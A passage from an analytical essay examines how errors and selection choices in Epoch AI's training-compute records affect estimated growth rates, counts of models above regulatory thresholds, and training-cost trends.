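It is less clear whether *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* follows the rule. Its estimate of k does, because Meta published the inputs for the Llama models. But estimating the rate of progress also requires a compute value for each frontier model, and an alternative estimate in the appendix uses all models with compute estimates. Ho and colleagues explain that they dropped distilled models from the main analysis, but in describing their method they don't mention excluding compute values inferred from benchmark scores.

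They seem to have kept at least some of these values, because their appendix counts nine models within a factor of √2 of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has ten models in that range, but the values for five of them come at least partly from benchmark scores. Excluding those five would leave too few models to reach nine, unless the paper counted several versions of one model separately or used records that Epoch AI added later. The paper's public code could show whether the values were kept.

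Including these inferred compute values would probably bias the estimate of progress downward. Epoch AI inferred them from curves for models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better. This method would underestimate the compute of a less efficient model from 2023, making it look more efficient than it was, and overestimate the compute of a more efficient model from late 2024, making it look less efficient. Both errors shrink the measured improvement. The bias is unlikely to matter much next to a range of 1× to 50×, but it could matter for the narrower estimate from all models, which is 2.7× a year with an interval of 1.1× to 6.5×.

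### Models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-4.5 is the only 2025 model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list whose training compute was inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI declined to use this method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, reasoning that the model came out later than the others and that algorithmic progress would make its compute look too high. The same objection applies to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, the same month Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro.

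Reasoning models are a more lasting obstacle, because longer reasoning can raise their scores without more training. Epoch AI therefore left the compute of o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro blank, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* leaves out ten reasoning models for a similar reason. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their analysis in late 2025 was a reasoning model. A curve fitted only to reasoning models would need enough of them with known training compute, and would have to account for how long each reasoned during the test.

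Two papers from 2026 try to infer the size of closed models instead. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measures models' accuracy on factual questions. It fits a line of accuracy against the logarithm of parameter count for 93 open-weight models, then uses that line to estimate the size of closed models from their accuracy. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* uses memorized text to set lower bounds for 21 closed models. It puts the main Google and Anthropic models at more than 400 billion parameters. For OpenAI, it finds the same lower bound for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 generations and interprets this as a ceiling on size. But matching lower bounds can't establish a ceiling, since the newer models could be much larger.

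Calculating compute with 6ND requires the number of training tokens as well as an accurate parameter count. For sparse models, the parameter count may also be the wrong one, because 6ND uses active parameters and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its calibration at 1.6 trillion, its total count.

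## The 4–5× a year trend: how errors in the records carry over

Epoch AI recommends 4× to 5× a year as the summary figure for recent growth in training compute. Researchers calculate such rates by fitting a line through dozens or hundreds of database records, many of which could be wrong by a factor of three or more. Random errors in single records have little effect on the line's slope, but errors that many records share can change it, as can the choice of which models to include.

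### Published growth rates

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated, from 15 systems, that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or almost 12× a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems and puts the doubling time since 2010 at about six months.

By May 2024 the database had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010. Epoch AI used these to calculate growth of 4.1× a year for notable models and 5.3× for frontier models, defined as the top 10 by compute at release. Frontier growth appeared to slow to 4.2× a year around 2018. Epoch AI later fitted a trend to 428 notable models and got 4.7× a year, although the headline on the page reporting this result gives 4.4×. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives 5× a year for frontier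 language models since 2020. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

| Estimate | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | Not listed | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 98 systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 3.8–5.3× (95%) | 5.6 months |
| Notable models, 333 estimates | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× (90%) | 5.9 months |
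| Frontier models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× (90%) | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, recent | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× (90%) | 5.8 months |
| Notable models, 428 estimates | 2010–September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2× (90%) | 5.4 months |
| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× (90%) | 5.2 months |

The gap between the estimates from 2018 and 2022 has little to do with errors in the records. In their own data, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months for roughly the period OpenAI had studied and 4.5 months for the years after that. For the two periods together they got 5.7 months, longer than for either period alone. This can happen because the earlier fitted line ends near 10²¹ FLOP and the later one starts lower, near 5 × 10¹⁹. Sevilla and colleagues think that a few companies began spending far more on training in late 2015, with systems such as AlphaGo.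 These very large models came at the end of OpenAI's period and made its line steeper.

### Fitting the line

Growth at a constant rate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The researchers therefore fit a log-linear model:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is training compute, t is the release date in years, and 10ᵇ is the growth factor per year. The fit minimizes the squared distances between the records and the line, which gives the slope:

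b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

In this formula, yᵢ is the logarithm of a model's recorded compute, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the dates and of yᵢ. An error in yᵢ changes the slope more the further the model's date is from the average date, so errors at either end of the period matter most and errors in the middle hardly change the slope.

An error in one record has a limited effect on the trend, even when the record is at the end of the period. Suppose a fit covers 42 models released at equal intervals over five years and finds growth of 5× a year. If the last model's compute were recorded as ten times too high, the rate would rise only to about 5.3×. Epoch AI has more than tripled its estimate for GPT-4.5, from 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its mid-2025 list to 2.1 × 10²⁶ in the table behind the 428-model fit. If GPT-4.5 were the last of the 42 models, this revision would raise the rate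 to about 5.2×. In the same table, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Most of the published intervals come from the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the records, with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits a line to this sample and repeats the process many times. Sevilla and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions. The interval is the middle 90% or 95% of the resulting slopes.

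### Random errors

If the errors in different records are independent, some values are too high and others too low. These errors add scatter around the trend line but don't bias its slope. The bootstrap already accounts for this scatter because the recorded values it resamples contain the errors.

The confidence levels, expressed as standard deviations, can be used to calculate how much uncertainty in the slope the errors alone would cause. The standard error of the slope is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of Σ (tᵢ − t̄)². For the 42 models above, that square root is 9.6. At the "Confident" level the standard error is 0.29 ÷ 9.6 = 0.030 OOM a year.

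| Confidence level of all 42 records | Standard deviation | 90% range around a rate of 5× |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 OOM | 4.5× to 5.6× |
| Likely | 0.61 OOM | 3.9× to 6.4× |
| Speculative | 0.91 OOM | 3.5× to 7.2× |

For notable models as a whole, random errors matter even less, because the models differ so much in size. The mean squared error Epoch AI reports for its 2024 fit implies that a typical notable model is 1.8 orders of magnitude from the trend line, or a factor of about 60. Errors at the "Confident" level would account for less than 3% of the variance around the line, and errors at the "Speculative" level for about a quarter.

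The length of the period affects the interval much more. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. Two years of data can't show whether growth has changed, even if every record is exact.

To allow for errors in the individual estimates, Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each estimate in the bootstrap by a random number between ½ and 2, a range they took from comparing two estimation methods on a few papers. On a log scale, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 OOM, a little over half of what "Confident" implies. Because the recorded values already contain their own errors, adding noise makes the interval slightly too wide. The larger limitation is that each estimate gets its own random factor, so the procedure can't show what would happen if many estimates were wrong in the same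 direction.

### Errors that change over time

If every recorded value were twice the true one, the trend line would be 0.3 orders of magnitude higher, but its slope would be the same. Epoch AI states the assumption that its estimates are unbiased, but the growth rate would still be correct if the bias were constant over time.

A bias that changes over time affects the growth rate. If it grows steadily to a factor of k over T years, it changes the yearly growth factor by a factor of k^(1/T). For example, if the records are accurate at first but drift steadily to half of the true compute over six years, the fitted yearly growth is too low by a factor of 2^(1/6) ≈ 1.12, and a published rate of 5× would mean a true rate of 5.6×. The bootstrap doesn't detect this drift because every sample it draws contains it.

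Even if only the models from the last of the six years were recorded at half their true compute, the estimated growth rate would be too low by a factor of 1.10. Leaving out reinforcement learning could cause this kind of error, since reinforcement learning used little compute before the reasoning models of late 2024.

Benchmark-based estimates probably have the opposite effect and raise the growth rate, because algorithmic progress makes newer models appear to have used more compute than they did. If such estimates grew from none of the records to half of them over six years, and were three times too high on average, the average bias across all records on a log scale would reach a factor of √3, or 1.7. That would make the annual growth rate too high by a factor of 1.10.

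Utilization is another possible source of drift. Epoch AI found that utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 a year among 22 models with an estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. If a compiler assumed 40% for every year, the yearly growth factor calculated from those hardware estimates would be about 10% too low. However, the sample is small, and utilization couldn't rise at that pace for long, since it would go from 30% to over 50% in less than six years.

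These errors partly cancel out, but their net effect is unknown. Each would change a 5× rate by about half a point.

### Which models to include

The choice of data can change the rate by more than that. Epoch AI tested several versions of the frontier fit on the same database in 2024:

| Fit to frontier models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One line from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
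| One line from 2010, older definition of frontier | 3.7× | 3.4–4.0× |
| Growth since 2018, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Growth since 2018, with both | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Growth since mid-2018, with both, allowing a sudden jump | 4.4× | 3.7–5.3× |

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in October 2017. Epoch AI considered them unusual because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. They also came just before the point where the fitted growth rate changes, so their very high values make growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Including them lowers the recent rate from 4.2× to 3.3× a year, which over five years means 390-fold growth instead of 1,300-fold.

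The records for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master have since changed. According to a 2021 analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite, GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. The table behind the 428-model fit lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times less, without explanation. Leaving out the simulated games would explain a drop of this kind. With the new values, AlphaGo Zero ranks fifth by compute at its release and AlphaGo Master tenth, so including them should affect the estimated trend much less than it did in 2024.

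The older definition, from the 2022 paper, counted a model as frontier if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average, on a log scale, of others released around the same time. Applying this definition to the 2024 data gives 3.7× instead of 5.3×, and the two 90% intervals don't overlap. Each interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling models under one definition, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which definition to use.

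Cottier and colleagues had a similar problem with training costs. When they selected models by their distance from the compute trend, the rule set a floor that excluded many early models, and the cost trend was flatter. They preferred selecting the top 10 models because adding smaller models to the database doesn't change the selection. The exact cutoff matters little, since Epoch AI found growth between 5.2× and 5.4× for any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20.

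### Overestimated and missing frontier models

Selecting the top models by recorded compute favors overestimates. Of two models with the same true compute, the one with the higher estimate is more likely to make the list. Sevilla and colleagues warned of a related problem, which is that outliers are likely to dominate a trend fitted to models that set a new compute record.

The size of the overestimate depends on how uncertain the records are. Suppose a frontier model's recorded compute is 3.6 OOM above the average notable model of its time, which is twice the typical scatter of 1.8 OOM. If true values and errors are both normally distributed on a log scale, the expected overestimate is the errors' share of the variance multiplied by this distance:

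- **Confident:** 2.6% × 3.6 OOM = 0.09 OOM, or a factor of 1.2
- **Likely:** 11% × 3.6 OOM = 0.41 OOM, or a factor of 2.6

Overestimating training compute by a constant factor wouldn't affect the growth rate. But developers of leading models have disclosed less over time, so the errors have probably grown. If records for these models went from "Confident" to "Likely" over six years, a true growth rate of 4.4× a year would appear as 5×. Compilers who check new estimates against similar models may catch some of the highest values, which would reduce this effect.

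Missing models can lower the estimated rate instead. A top-10 or top-5 fit works only if the database has compute values for the largest models, and it has few for the closed models of 2026. If a frontier model has no compute value, a smaller model takes its place on the list. In a six-year fit, if the substitutes used one-third as much compute as the missing models throughout the last year, a true rate of 5× would appear as about 4.3×.

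If the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 5× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Growth may have slowed, or nobody outside the companies may be able to estimate the training compute of their newest models.

The dashboard's rate may therefore describe growth only up to 2025. Epoch AI says on the dashboard that the trend for the top 5 language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5× a year, a rise of that size takes 5.7 years, from January 2020 to autumn 2025. By November 2026, the same rate would have produced a rise of about 60,000-fold. Rounding in the published factor probably doesn't explain the difference.

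Recent years are also incomplete because models enter the database late. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) left out all data from 2024 for this reason. Leaving out a partial year widens the interval, but it avoids fitting the trend to a year represented only by the models that happened to be recorded first.

### Chips, training time and chip speed

Epoch AI also uses the records to work out why compute has grown. Since the hardware method multiplies chip speed, number of chips, training time and utilization, their growth factors should multiply to that of compute. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each of the first three for frontier models since 2018:

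| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× |
| Training time | 1.53× |
| Product of these three rates | 3.65× |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17× |

The product falls short by a factor of 1.14 a year, which would compound to 2.2 over six years. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. Some records give the chip type but not the training time, and others give compute but no hardware details, so each trend line describes a different set of models.

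To check this, Epoch AI multiplied the three values for each model that had all of them and fitted one line to the products. The result was 4.27× a year, close to the direct 4.17×. Missing data therefore explains the original gap better than rising utilization does. Rising utilization alone would nearly close the gap, since 3.65 × 1.1 = 4.0, but the 4.27× comes close to the direct estimate without including utilization.

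The agreement between 4.27× and 4.17× doesn't independently confirm the growth in compute, because for records based on the hardware method, the compilers calculated the compute value from the same chips and hours. The check does show that separate growth rates are unreliable when they come from different sets of models.

On a log scale, more chips account for about 41% of the growth in the product, longer training for 33% and faster chips for 27%. These shares also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI calculates that the number of chips accounts for 40% of the growth for the top 10 models and 48% for the top 5. If the fit starts in 2017 instead of 2018, the estimated growth in chip speed is 1.6× a year instead of 1.4×.

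In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by 1.4× a year. It expects developers to avoid runs longer than about nine months, because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. It forecast that the trend would reach that limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

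The 1.53× rate from the other analysis would bring the date forward by about six months if both trends passed through the same point in early 2025. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would slow from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could offset this by adding chips faster.

### Counts above a threshold

The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. An error in a model's record can put it on the wrong side of this threshold. A model listed at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 0.18 OOM above it. At the "Confident" level, where the standard deviation is 0.29 OOM, that is a margin of 0.61 standard deviations, so the chance that the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is about 73%. The chance falls to 61% at the "Likely" level and 58% at "Speculative".

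These percentages assume that, on a log scale, models are about equally common just above and just below the recorded value. Kumar and Manning's results support this. They found that models ten times larger receive about ten times as much of the total training compute in a given year, which implies roughly the same number of models in each order of magnitude. The assumption is less safe very close to the frontier because there are few larger models.

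The table behind Epoch AI's 428-model fit has 23 models at or above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, eight of them within a factor of two of it. Another 11 are below the threshold by less than a factor of two. If all the records had independent errors at the "Confident" level, three or four of the 23 would actually be below the threshold, and three or four of the 11 would be above it. The total would therefore be about right, but the list would include several wrong models.

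Shared errors don't cancel in this way. If every value near the threshold were twice the true one, the eight closest models would all drop off the list. Counts at a higher threshold are also more sensitive to errors because fewer models reach it. Only three models in the same table are above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), and using the earlier estimate for GPT-4.5 would reduce that count to two.

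Forecasts of future counts combine these records with a growth rate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest training run grows by 4.6× a year and projects 235 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning forecast 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. They assume that total AI compute grows by 4.1× a year, a weighted average of 6.3× from the database and 3.4× from an analysis of chip supply. They chose the weights by judgment, giving the lower figure three times as much weight.

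An error in the size of the largest run has a moderate effect on such forecasts. Kumar and Manning expect developers to release 14 to 16 models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run. If models are evenly spread on a log scale, doubling the compute of every model puts four or five more a year above a fixed threshold. If the error is in the growth rate, the gap between the forecast and the true value widens each year.

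The totals also depend on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, but a regulator might count them as two. In 2023, only 44 of 70 notable base models had a compute value, and Epoch AI's projections leave out the other 26. Epoch AI says the true number of models above a threshold of 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times its projection.

### Training costs

Cottier and colleagues used the database to estimate that the cost of training frontier models grew by 2.4× a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. They estimated that a single model's cost could be off by a factor of three to five. When they used cloud rental prices instead of the cost of owning the hardware, costs were about twice as high on average but growth was similar, at 2.6× a year, as expected from a bias that multiplies every estimate by roughly the same factor.

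Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs had a larger effect, raising growth to 2.9× a year. Google doesn't sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost, and any error in that estimate affects every model trained on them. Starting from the $40 million they give for GPT-4, the cost of the largest run would reach $1 billion in 3.7 years at 2.4× growth, or in 3.0 years at 2.9×. The November 2026 dashboard puts growth in training costs at 3.5× a year.
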